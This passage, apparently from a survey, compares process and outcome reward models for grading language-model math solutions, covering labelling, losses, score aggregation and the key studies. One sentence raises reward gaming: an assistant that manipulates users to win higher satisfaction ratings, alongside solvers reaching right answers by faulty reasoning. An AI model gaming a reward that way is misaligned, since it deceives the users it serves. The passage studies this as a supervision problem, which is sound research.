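The Qwen team compared this with the other sources of labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight sampled endings per step and once with a general-purpose 72-billion-parameter model as annotator. They trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on each set of labels, plus one on the Math-Shepherd data and one on PRM800K. The ProcessBench scores below combine how often a grader finds the first error in a faulty solution with how often it passes a sound one.

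| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled endings (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Sampled endings (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| AI annotator (Qwen) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels came out best on average with the smallest dataset, but PRM800K also has different problems and a different solver, so the labels may not deserve all the credit. The two Qwen rows are the cleaner comparison, because only the labelling method differs. Sampled endings won on grade-school problems and lost badly on olympiad problems, as the 2% example would lead one to expect. (When the team judged the graders by the final answers they selected, the order changed and the gaps shrank to under two points.)

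The Qwen grader trained on sampled endings passed 91% of sound GSM8K solutions but only 54% of sound Omni-MATH solutions. With AI labels, the Omni-MATH figure was 95%. Training on many correct steps marked wrong would explain the 54% pass rate. A grader trained on the Math-Shepherd data, also labelled from sampled endings, passed 95% of sound Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4% of the errors in faulty ones. So sampled endings can make a grader too harsh or too lenient, probably depending on the problems and the completer.

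The two automatic methods fail for different reasons, so their agreement is some evidence that a label is correct. The Qwen team kept only the solutions in which both methods put the first error in the same place, or both found none. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a grader trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the full set of AI labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, repeats the advice to filter for consensus. However, the discarded solutions are probably harder than average, so the filter may remove some of the cases where a grader most needs training.

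AI labels also won't teach a grader to detect kinds of errors that the annotating model can't detect. According to *SCAN* (2025), training on these labels essentially "distills the error-detection ability of large models" into smaller graders.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated reading could replace a reference answer as a way to make the annotator more reliable. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times without the reference answer. Each step's label was the majority verdict of the 16 readings. For the training example, they used one of the readings that matched the majority on every step.

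| How the annotator read each solution | ProcessBench score of the resulting grader |
|---|---|
| Once, without the answer | 63.9 |
| With the reference answer | 66.4 |
| 16 times, without the answer | 67.5 |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, in which an annotator given the answer tends to accept flawed steps when the solution reaches that answer and reject sound steps when it doesn't. This fits what Yeadon and colleagues saw when they gave checkers the answers to physics problems. Still, providing the answer did help compared with a single reading without it, and the difference between the last two rows is small. A fairer test of the reference answer would give it to an annotator that also reads each solution 16 times.

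The researchers also marked 788 steps themselves without looking at the synthetic labels. Majority labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single reading. If each of the 16 readings had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the model often repeats the same mistake across readings, which more votes won't fix.

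An 89% match per step also leaves many solutions with at least one wrong label. The solutions averaged 10.5 steps, so if the disagreements were scattered at random, only about 29% of solutions would have every label right ($0.89^{10.5}$). Disagreements probably cluster in the harder solutions, which would make the true share higher.

ScalePRM needs no answer key, so in principle it could supply labels in fields that lack one. Rahman and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, where they could check the labels. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies AI annotation to data analysis. A first model marks the steps and identifies the kind of error in each bad one. Human experts check only the reasoning behind the resulting error categories, which is far less work than reviewing every step. A second model then uses the checked categories as examples when it assigns the final labels.

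### Choosing which solutions to label

Human labels improve a grader more if people don't spend time on solutions it already handles well. Uesato and colleagues labelled only problems where the most common answer among the solver's attempts was wrong. Lightman and colleagues instead selected individual solutions that the current grader scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. If the answer check is right, the grader must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. In each of ten rounds, they sent the highest-scoring ones to labellers and then retrained the grader.

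Collecting PRM800K a second time without the selection would have been too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues estimated the benefit of selection in a simulation. They trained a small grader on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. They then chose a subset, of which 80% were the wrong-answer solutions this grader rated most convincing and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Their largest grader labelled the subset in place of humans, and they trained more small graders on those labels. Comparing how fast performance rose with and without selection, they estimated that selection improved data efficiency about 2.6 times, so 1,000 selected solutions would be worth about 2,600 random ones.

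There are several reasons to treat the 2.6 as a rough figure:

- The labels came from a model. That model had itself learned from PRM800K, so it may be unusually reliable on the kind of solution that the selection picks out.
- Graders trained on the largest selected set, 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. The researchers suspect that taking a fifth of the pool left too little variety.
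- Retraining the selecting grader between rounds made the process unstable and brought no improvement. The human collection did retrain between rounds, so the 2.6 doesn't describe the procedure that produced PRM800K.

Selecting wrong answers also leaves the dataset with few examples of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, since only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly. And the method requires an answer key to identify which convincing solutions are wrong.

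Wu and colleagues use the grader's uncertainty to select solutions for experts to review, which requires no answer key. Their grader reads a solution $N$ times and each time names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. Its consistency is the share of readings that give the most common verdict. If the grader names step 3 in four of eight readings, step 5 in two and no error in two, its consistency is 0.5. Solutions with the lowest consistency make up 80% of what the experts see. The other 20% are solutions on which the grader is consistent, because a grader can be confidently wrong and selecting by uncertainty alone would miss these errors.

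Wu and colleagues also make each solution quicker to read. Recent reasoning models write long working full of false starts and repeated calculations, and a person who has to mark every line will not mark many solutions. So another model first rewrites the working as a short series of steps, about seven on average in their test set, and experts mark the first error in the rewritten version. The team collected more than 40,000 expert annotations this way, on problems from school to undergraduate level.

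The saving has a drawback, because the experts judge only the summary, not the original working. The rewriting instructions ask for a solution with no logical gaps but also forbid adding anything new. A model can't obey both if the original has a gap, so the summary may hide it. A summary can also introduce gaps. When Wu and colleagues ran their grader on the DeepSeek-R1 dataset, they used the solver's own short solutions, and gaps in those summaries caused two of the six false alarms.

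Three experts read every solution alongside a reference solution. They accept a flawed step if two or three sentences would fix it. A solution is labeled sound only if all three accept it, and faulty only if at least two mark errors within two steps of each other. If only one expert objects, the solution gets no label, so disputed cases are excluded, as they were from *ProcessBench*.

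## Training the grader and turning step scores into one verdict

Developers build a grader by taking a language model that can already follow mathematics and training it further on the labels. Outcome and process graders can start from the same model and read the same solutions. They differ in where the model makes a prediction and which label the training compares that prediction with.

### What each grader learns to predict

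An outcome grader makes a prediction after every token of the solution, and the target is the same each time. Let $l$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $f_t$ be the grader's prediction after token $t$. A common training loss for a solution of $n$ tokens is

$$L_{\text{outcome}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (f_t - l)^2$$

Training adjusts the model to minimize this sum across all the solutions. To score a finished solution, Lightman and colleagues use only $f_n$, the prediction at the last token, which is based on the whole solution, including the answer.

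A process grader makes one prediction per step, right after the step's last token. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the label for step $t$ is "correct" and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the grader's probability that the step is correct. Let $z$ be the last labelled step, which is either the first error or the end of the solution. The usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{process}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{z} \left[ c_t \log p_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-p_t) \right]$$

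Confident mistakes increase the loss the most. When a step is wrong, a grader that predicts a 0.6 probability that it is correct adds 0.92 to the loss, and one that predicts 0.99 adds 4.6.

Lightman and colleagues had the grader predict a single token (positive, negative or neutral) after each step, so they could train it like any other language model and score all the steps in one pass. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team instead replaced the part of the model that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a number. They used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. The two versions did about equally well on 3 million unfiltered samples, but after consensus filtering halved the data, the hard-label version was clearly better. Because the team changed the label and the loss together, we can't tell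 from this comparison which of them mattered.

Most steps are correct, even in solutions with wrong answers. Such solutions make up most of PRM800K, yet 73% of its labelled steps are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that training with cross-entropy on such imbalanced labels produces graders that accept too many incorrect steps. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader correctly identified 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones.

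Some of that gap may come from the cut-off rather than the training. If nine in ten steps of a certain kind are correct, an accurate grader will score each at about 0.9, and a cut-off of 0.5 will pass the incorrect one too. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large grader was slightly biased towards positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller graders, they counted a step as wrong if the grader gave it more than a 20% chance of a negative label.

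### Chance of success against correctness so far

An outcome grader also produces scores partway through a solution, and Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved what these scores estimate. Suppose ten training solutions begin with the same two lines and three of them reach the right answer. The grader has to give all ten the same score $v$ at the end of the second line, because it has seen the same text each time. The loss at that point is

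$$3(v-1)^2 + 7v^2$$

which is smallest at $v = 0.3$. In general, the best score for a beginning is the share of solutions with that beginning that end correctly, which is an estimate of

$$P(\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{problem, steps so far})$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the value of a position. Once the answer is written, the score changes from a forecast to an estimate of whether that answer is right.

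In the proof, the grader can choose the best score for every beginning separately. In practice, few long solutions share their exact wording. If a beginning occurs only once in the training data, the score that minimises the loss is 0 or 1, so the grader has to generalise from similar beginnings to give a useful estimate. The estimate also depends on the solver that wrote the training solutions, since a stronger solver would have a better chance of success from the same position.

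In the Game of 24, one of the two tasks that Yu and colleagues used, a step can be correct but have no value for reaching the answer. The player has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step "4 − 3 = 1" is correct, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make more than 4. The step "1 × 2 = 2" leaves 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. A process grader should give both steps full marks, but a perfect outcome grader would give the first one zero.

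Yu and colleagues therefore recommend outcome labels for guiding a search, where the system scores several partial solutions and continues only the best. A 7-billion-parameter solver scored 78.7% on the Game of 24 when their grader guided it with 20 sampled candidates per step. It scored 11% when it wrote a single solution and 11.7% with majority voting over 100 solutions. They accept that annotators could mark whether a step is helpful as well as correct, but this would make labelling even more expensive.

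A step's value, meaning the solver's chance of success from that point, is the wrong measure for judging the intermediate steps of a finished argument. A wrong step that the solver often repairs can have a higher value than a correct step on a hard problem. The Qwen team use this distinction between value and correctness to explain why their graders trained on sampled endings were poor at finding errors. The labels from those endings measure each step's chance of success, so the graders learned something close to value.

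### From step scores to a solution score

A process grader returns a list of scores, whereas best-of-N needs one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues define that number as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it as the product

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

The step scores can be multiplied even though the steps of a proof are not independent, because the labels stop at the first error. The grader trains only on steps with no earlier error, so $p_t$ estimates the chance that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier ones are, and the chain rule of probability allows such conditional chances to be multiplied. Uesato and colleagues instead labeled every line after a mistake as incorrect. Under their labels, the last score already estimates the chance that every step is correct, so multiplying the scores would count the same possible errors several times.

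Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the chain rule into the training. Their grader predicts the chance $h_t$ that step $t$ is the first to go wrong, given that no earlier step did. For a faulty solution, one part of the loss is

$$-\log\left[h_z \prod_{t<z}(1-h_t)\right]$$

With $p_t = 1 - h_t$, this equals the cross-entropy loss above, so a grader trained on labels up to the first error already learns these conditional chances. The new part is a term that lowers the whole product when the final answer is wrong. The benefit was modest. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, a 3-billion-parameter grader trained this way picked a correct solution from 128 candidates for 56.6% of problems, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary process grader. With 8 candidates, it did slightly worse (53.0% against 54.2%).

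Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step score instead of the product, and counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive. They measured the share of problems for which the grader's choice among 1,860 solutions was correct:

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best variant solves four more of the 500 test problems than the worst. The chosen variant counts neutral steps as positive and multiplies the step scores, which creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

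Similar averages can hide opposite rankings. The table below applies four rules to three made-up solutions. (The geometric mean is the $T$-th root of the product of $T$ scores, which removes the direct effect of length.)

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30 steps at 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
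| 19 steps at 0.99, one at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The product ranks the ten-step solution above the thirty-step one, and every other rule does the reverse. If the scores are accurate conditional probabilities, the product is right, because thirty small risks add up to more than ten somewhat larger ones. But graders are rarely that accurate near 1. Suppose a grader gives 0.98 to steps that are 99.9% certain. A sound argument of 100 such steps would get a product of 0.13, when the correct value is 0.90. The minimum avoids this error, but it treats thirty doubtful steps as no worse than one.

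*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) justifies using the minimum by the "weakest link" principle, that a single error invalidates a whole proof. The product fits this principle equally well, since both methods give zero if any step is certainly wrong and one if all steps are certainly right. They differ only in how they combine uncertain scores. In the paper's experiments, the average did slightly better than the minimum, which is surprising given how highly the average rates the third solution in the table. Perhaps very low scores are rare in solutions whose other steps score highly, or are often false alarms.

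Another weakness of the product is that leaving out a step can raise the score. If nothing else changes, dropping one step from the ten-step solution raises its product from 0.60 to 0.63, while the minimum and the geometric mean stay the same. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how often this affects which solution is selected. The test deleted one step from a solution in a pool of 32, put the shortened version into the pool in place of another candidate, and had the grader score it afresh. Across seven graders and two sets of problems, the selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Replacing a candidate can also change the selection by removing the previous winner. In the 96% of cases where the previous winner stayed in the pool, every change was to the shortened solution.

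The effect was much smaller for the Qwen grader, at 1 to 2 points, and could be due to chance. With the same grader, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions for 216 of 500 unedited MATH problems, but their accuracies were nearly equal, at 74.4% and 73.8%. In 149 of those 216 cases, both solutions had the right answer, so final-answer accuracy could not distinguish between the rules. The choice of rule hardly matters to a user who only wants the answer, but nobody has yet measured which rule picks the best argument.

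Some graders work best when only the last step's score is used. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a process grader on soft labels from sampled endings and found that the last score beat both the product and the minimum. Sun and colleagues found that the last score did poorly for graders trained on human step labels, and much better for mixed graders and those trained on sampled endings. This fits the difference between value and correctness. If the scores are forecasts of success, the last one has the most information, and multiplying it by earlier forecasts only reintroduces doubts that the solver has since resolved. If the scores instead measure whether each step is correct, the last one doesn't reflect earlier mistakes.

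A process grader can be used as an outcome grader by reading only its last score. Used this way, the process grader that Snell and colleagues trained still selected better solutions than their outcome grader. They suggest that the step labels helped the model learn a better internal representation of the problem. If so, training on step labels would be useful even when only the last score is read.

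### Graders that write out their checking

The graders described above must produce each score in a single pass, but a generative grader can redo a calculation or try a different approach while it writes out its checking. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM, a family of generative graders, using very few step labels.

Khalifa and colleagues began with solutions from PRM800K and had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write four checks of each one, with a verdict on every step. They kept a check only if all of its verdicts matched the human labels, it followed the required format and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 checks, roughly balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. Then they trained several reasoning models to imitate the checks, using the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The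 human labels served only to filter the checks, and the 1,000 checks used about 8,100 of them. The conventional process grader they trained for comparison used 712,000.

ThinkPRM needs no rule for combining step scores. After the check, the researchers add the question "Is the solution correct?" and compute

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

from the model's probabilities for the next word. By then the model has usually made up its mind, so the scores cluster near 0 and 1. That makes it hard to rank several solutions that all pass. Khalifa and colleagues partly get around this by averaging the scores from four or eight separate checks.

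Training raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench from 72.8 to 87.3. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 5.0 to 76.3. Much of the smallest version's gain probably came from giving usable verdicts more often, not from better judgment. Before training, 51% of its checks gave no usable verdict, often because it got stuck in a loop or tried to solve the problem itself. Training cut this to 1.4%.

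The wording of the request also has a large effect on untrained models. Khalifa and colleagues tried three formats on OlympiadBench:

| What the prompt asks for | QwQ-32B-Preview | R1-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for the whole solution | 50.6 | 72.8 |
| The first wrong step, then yes or no | 65.4 | 77.7 |
| A verdict on every step | 40.1 | 73.3 |

QwQ's score differs by 25 points between the best and worst formats, which is larger than the gain many papers report from a new training method. Changing a few words could move a score by 3 or 4 points. The ThinkPRM paper includes no such comparison for its trained models, so we don't know how much training reduces this sensitivity.

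To find out whether the step labels were necessary, Khalifa and colleagues filtered a larger set of checks in two ways. One filter kept a check if all its step verdicts matched the human labels, which left 65,000. The other kept a check if its last verdict agreed with whether the final answer was correct, which left 128,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter grader trained on the second set was clearly worse at guiding a search, despite having nearly twice as many examples. A check with several wrong step verdicts can still give the right overall verdict, and the second filter keeps it as a training example.

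ThinkPRM also takes far more computing than a grader that scores in a single pass, because it writes out its checks. Calling one step incorrect can also bias it toward calling later steps incorrect. Still, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had similar success with a small dataset in *GenPRM*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on 23,000 examples, and with extra computing for its checks, it outperformed a conventional grader ten times its size on ProcessBench.

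### Rewarding only the outcome verdict

Fan and colleagues went further and used no step labels. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), needs only 3,200 outcome labels. The model marks each step, but only its prediction of the outcome affects the reward.

The training works by comparing several checks of the same solution. If $r_i$ is 1 when check $i$ predicts the outcome correctly and 0 otherwise, then each of $G$ checks gets the advantage

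$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose two of eight checks are right. Those two each get 0.75, and the other six each get −0.25. The algorithm makes every token of the two successful checks more likely, including their step marks, and every token of the others less likely. Training therefore changes the step marks even though nobody has labelled them. If accurate step-checking tends to produce correct predictions, it will become more common.

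Fan and colleagues support this with a bound from information theory. Let $R$ be what the model can tell from the solution before it writes anything, $Z$ the written check, $Y$ the true step labels and $D$ the true outcome. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $P_e$ is the grader's error rate on outcomes and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Then the information that the check carries about the step labels satisfies

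$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

If the outcome seems equally likely to go either way at first sight, the first term is 1 bit. With a 10% error rate, the second is 0.47 bits, and if the step labels almost determine the outcome, the third might be 0.1 bits. The check must then provide at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

The bound can never exceed 1 bit, because the outcome is either right or wrong, and knowing only that some step is wrong could supply that whole bit. Finding which of ten equally suspect steps is wrong takes another 3.3 bits. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a grader that becomes good at predicting outcomes without learning where the errors are.

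Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. A version of the same model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning improved at both. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the checks start getting shorter. A developer can watch for both signs without step labels.

Their other tests help to explain where the improvement comes from:

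- **Without written checking.** When the model had to give its marks immediately, training raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it could write first.
- **Training on solving instead.** The same starting model, trained to solve problems, became better at one of two competitions but scored 62.8 on ProcessBench. TIPS brought it to 77.7.
- **Older outcome-only methods.** Two earlier ways of getting step scores from outcome labels, which involve no written checks, reached 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 solutions.
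- **Reading the checks.** Two annotators with doctoral-level training looked at 60 cases. The grader had located the first error in 47 of them, and in 38 of those it also explained the error correctly.

ThinkPRM does badly in the same comparison. Fan and colleagues list its 14-billion-parameter version at 53.9 on OlympiadBench, where Khalifa and colleagues reported 87.3. The two teams were probably scoring different tasks. Fan and colleagues require the grader to name the first wrong step. In the ThinkPRM paper, the untrained models' scores come from a yes-or-no prompt, and the random baseline of 39.1 is far higher than a grader would get by guessing the position of an error.

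The results for outcome labels also seem to conflict, since Khalifa and colleagues got worse graders from them and Fan and colleagues got very good ones. A difference in training methods could explain this. Imitation trains the grader to copy every check that passes the filter, including those that were right by luck. TIPS also rewards lucky checks, but it penalises failed ones, so careless checking that succeeds half the time earns little net reward. The starting models differ too, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

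A grader trained on outcome labels can still judge individual steps well. TIPS was trained this way, yet it locates errors better than the conventional process graders in the comparison, including one trained on human step labels. This is partly because the starting model could already check steps reasonably well. Its ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 before training to 85.2 afterwards, so outcome training may mostly have made it use an existing skill more consistently.

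This depends on a close connection between steps and outcome. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools, TIPS only raised the same model's accuracy at finding the first bad action from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that agents often fail because they never took some necessary action, so no visible step is clearly wrong. The connection is also weaker in mathematics when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer by luck. The TIPS format allows a grader to mark a step as invalid and still predict a correct final answer, but a check that overlooks the bad step earns the same reward.

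## What direct comparisons of the two kinds of label have found

Fan and colleagues trained a grader to judge steps well using only outcome labels, so step labels aren't strictly necessary. To find out whether step labels are worth collecting, researchers have to compare graders that differ as little as possible except in their labels. In such comparisons, process graders have done as well as or better than outcome graders in mathematics, but they have not kept that advantage in other subjects, where AI models supplied the step labels.

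The two best-known comparisons appeared in 2022 and 2023. Leading models now solve nearly all the problems those studies used, so the scores are out of date and only the differences between scores still matter.

### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, with 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Their main result compares two ways of training the solver. One solver learned from outcomes through expert iteration, which began with five worked examples in the prompt and kept solutions with correct final answers. The other learned from process, which here meant imitating the worked solutions people had written for GSM8K.

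At test time, each solver generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority voting or by weighted voting with a grader. To measure trace error, annotators read 200 solutions with correct answers from each system.

| Solver learned from | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
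| Human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct final answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Without a grader, the two solvers gave wrong answers about equally often. The 1.2-point gap is about 16 questions and could easily be due to chance. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained solver's correct answers came from faulty reasoning, against 11.4% of the process-trained solver's, a difference that checking only final answers would miss. The annotators often disagreed about these solutions, but the ratio between the solvers is about the same whether one counts the solutions that both annotators rejected or those that at least one did.

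The last two rows of the table use the same solver, so they compare the graders. The process grader did better by about nine questions in 1,319 and two solutions in 200, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 step-labelled solutions, so they made the process grader by training the finished outcome grader further on those labels. The comparison therefore measures how much a small number of step labels adds to an outcome grader, which was very little.

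Poor step labels can produce a worse grader than outcome labels do. The researchers also tried labelling steps by a rule that matched intermediate numbers against known solutions. With the resulting grader, 15.9% of final answers were wrong, slightly more than with the outcome grader.

More surprisingly, the outcome grader agreed more often with the human step labels than with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on. On 913 steps from 162 solutions, the agreement rates were 85% and 77%. In the bird problem, for instance, a grader that approves the three correct multiplications agrees with the annotators but not with the outcome labels.

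Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally and compare. They found much the same pattern when they looked only at the last line, where the answer is already written. This suggests that uncertainty about how a solution will end is not the whole explanation, although it would often lead a grader that approves reasonable-looking early lines to contradict the outcome label. At the last line, the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the grader must have rejected some of these solutions even though an outcome label would approve them. The set contained only 162 solutions, so there can't have been many such cases.

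The trace errors in the table also support this conclusion. Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct answers, so a grader that judged only answers could not reduce it. But using the outcome grader to choose solutions cut the second solver's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%.

This probably worked because faulty steps in grade-school arithmetic nearly always lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues therefore warn against generalising to other domains, where bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

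Using the outcome grader to train the solver also helped. The outcome-trained solver's trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when it learned from solutions the grader picked instead of every solution with a correct answer. For solvers that began with human-written solutions, the choice of grader made little difference. With the outcome grader, trace error was 3.4% and 12.7% of final answers were wrong. With the process grader, the figures were 3.8% and 12.9%.

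The process grader had a clearer advantage only when choosing solutions one step at a time. In preliminary tests, choosing this way rather than among complete solutions raised the rate of wrong answers by about 1 percentage point with the process grader and 3 with the outcome grader. This fits poorly with the argument by Yu and colleagues that outcome labels are better for guiding a search, although the main problem here was the solver, which often made the same mistake in all 96 attempts at a step.

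Uesato and colleagues also let the system abstain when the grader gave its chosen solution a low score. When it skipped 30% of the questions, the share of wrong answers among the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, and skipping half lowered it to 1.5%. Going by these rates, skipping 30%, or 396 of the 1,319 questions, withheld roughly 160 wrong answers and 235 right ones.

Abstaining cut errors roughly fivefold with both graders, but only about threefold for the outcome-trained solver. The researchers suggest that a grader's confidence estimates are more accurate when the steps it reads are mostly sound, though they didn't test this.

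### Competition problems in 2023

Lightman and colleagues reached a different conclusion with stronger models, harder problems and far more step labels. Their large graders started from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences. Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the process grader picked one with the correct final answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome grader did only slightly better than majority voting. The process grader's lead grew with the number of solutions, so it was better at searching a large pool without choosing a convincing but wrong solution.

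However, the two graders trained on very different data. The process grader trained on PRM800K, whose selection of convincing wrong solutions gave that grader an advantage. The outcome grader trained on randomly sampled solutions, but had about ten times as many.

Lightman and colleagues couldn't remove the difference by training the outcome grader on PRM800K too, because so few of its solutions reach the correct answer. They tried adding random solutions to PRM800K and training the outcome grader on the mixture, but the grader got no better.

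They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the label changed. They took base models pretrained with about 200 times less computing than GPT-4 and sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. They then labelled each set of solutions in three ways:

- **Step labels from the large process grader**, up to the first step it judged wrong.
- **Outcome labels from the large process grader**, which marked a solution correct only if every step passed.
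- **Outcome labels from the answer key**, which marked a solution correct if the final answer matched.

Each small grader then chose among 500 solutions per test problem. The graders trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Those trained on outcome labels did noticeably better when the labels came from the large grader than when they came from the answer key.

Comparing the three sets of labels separates two possible advantages of process supervision. The answer key marks lucky answers as correct, while the large grader rejects many of them, so the gap in results between these two kinds of outcome label shows roughly how much harm lucky answers do. The large grader's outcome and process labels reject the same solutions, so the remaining gap between them must come from the process labels showing where the mistake is.

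Lightman and colleagues consider outcome labels from the large grader the fairer baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of lucky answers, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. The larger gap is the relevant one for a developer who has only an answer key and so can't get the large grader's labels. The smaller gap is more accurate for fields where people have to read an argument to judge its conclusion.

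The experiment has its own limits. The labels came from a model trained on human step labels, so even its outcome labels contain some of what people taught it about steps. The comparison also gives each method the same number of solutions. That is fair if people have to read every solution, since deciding whether a solution is sound takes about as much work as finding its first mistake. But if an answer key exists, outcome labels cost almost nothing, and a developer could get far more of them for the same money.

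To check that the large graders hadn't merely benefited from familiar problems, the researchers tested them on exams released after they had compiled the training data. These were AP exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and the AMC, a mathematics competition for school pupils. Each grader chose among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome grader | Process grader | Majority voting |
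|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The process grader's overall lead of 9.1 points over the outcome grader amounts to about 21 questions, or roughly two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be a good deal smaller or larger. The two graders were only three or four questions apart on the AMC, so the lead on fresh questions comes mostly from the three easier AP exams. On all three, the outcome grader did worse than majority voting because it too often rejected the most common answer when that answer was correct. It beat majority voting overall only because of its AMC results.

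Lightman and colleagues divided the MATH test problems into five groups by how often the solver got them right, and the process grader did better than the outcome grader in every group. On the easiest problems, the outcome grader's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions rose, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored too highly. The process grader's accuracy did not fall. Its training on convincing wrong solutions may have contributed to this, along with the step labels.

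### Whether the number of labels explains the disagreement

Lightman and colleagues think the two studies disagree because the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, which found a tie, compared a small number of step-labelled solutions with a large number of outcome-labelled ones. In Lightman and colleagues' own small experiment, graders trained on a few step-labelled solutions did about as well as graders trained on many outcome-labelled ones, and with more step-labelled solutions they did better. Uesato and colleagues had 1,560 solutions with step labels and about 680,000 with outcome labels (96 for each training problem), while Lightman and colleagues had 75,000 with step labels.

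The two papers also seem to disagree about which method needs less data, because they measure data differently. Uesato and colleagues report that outcome supervision needed less labelling, measured by human work, while Lightman and colleagues report that process supervision reached the same results with fewer labelled solutions.

The scale explanation is plausible, but the 2022 results can't confirm it. The process grader in that study had already trained on all the outcome labels, so the study didn't compare a few step labels against many outcome labels. The problems and the base model also differed between the studies. Step labels have less to add on grade-school problems, because wrong reasoning rarely reaches the right answer and a grader can learn to spot bad steps from outcomes alone.

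A later experiment suggests that easy problems alone don't remove process supervision's advantage. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of grader from the same models on PRM800K and had them choose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. The process grader beat the outcome grader, which did worse than majority voting when trained from the smaller of two base models. This fits the idea that process graders do better even on GSM8K when step labels are plentiful. But the outcome grader's poor results may come partly from its training data, since Lightman and colleagues had thought PRM800K unsuitable for training outcome graders.

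A cleaner test would be to train separate graders on GSM8K, each starting from the same untrained model, with increasing numbers of step-labelled solutions. Until someone runs that test, the number of labels probably explains the largest part of the difference, and the difficulty of the problems probably explains some of the rest.

### The credit-assignment argument

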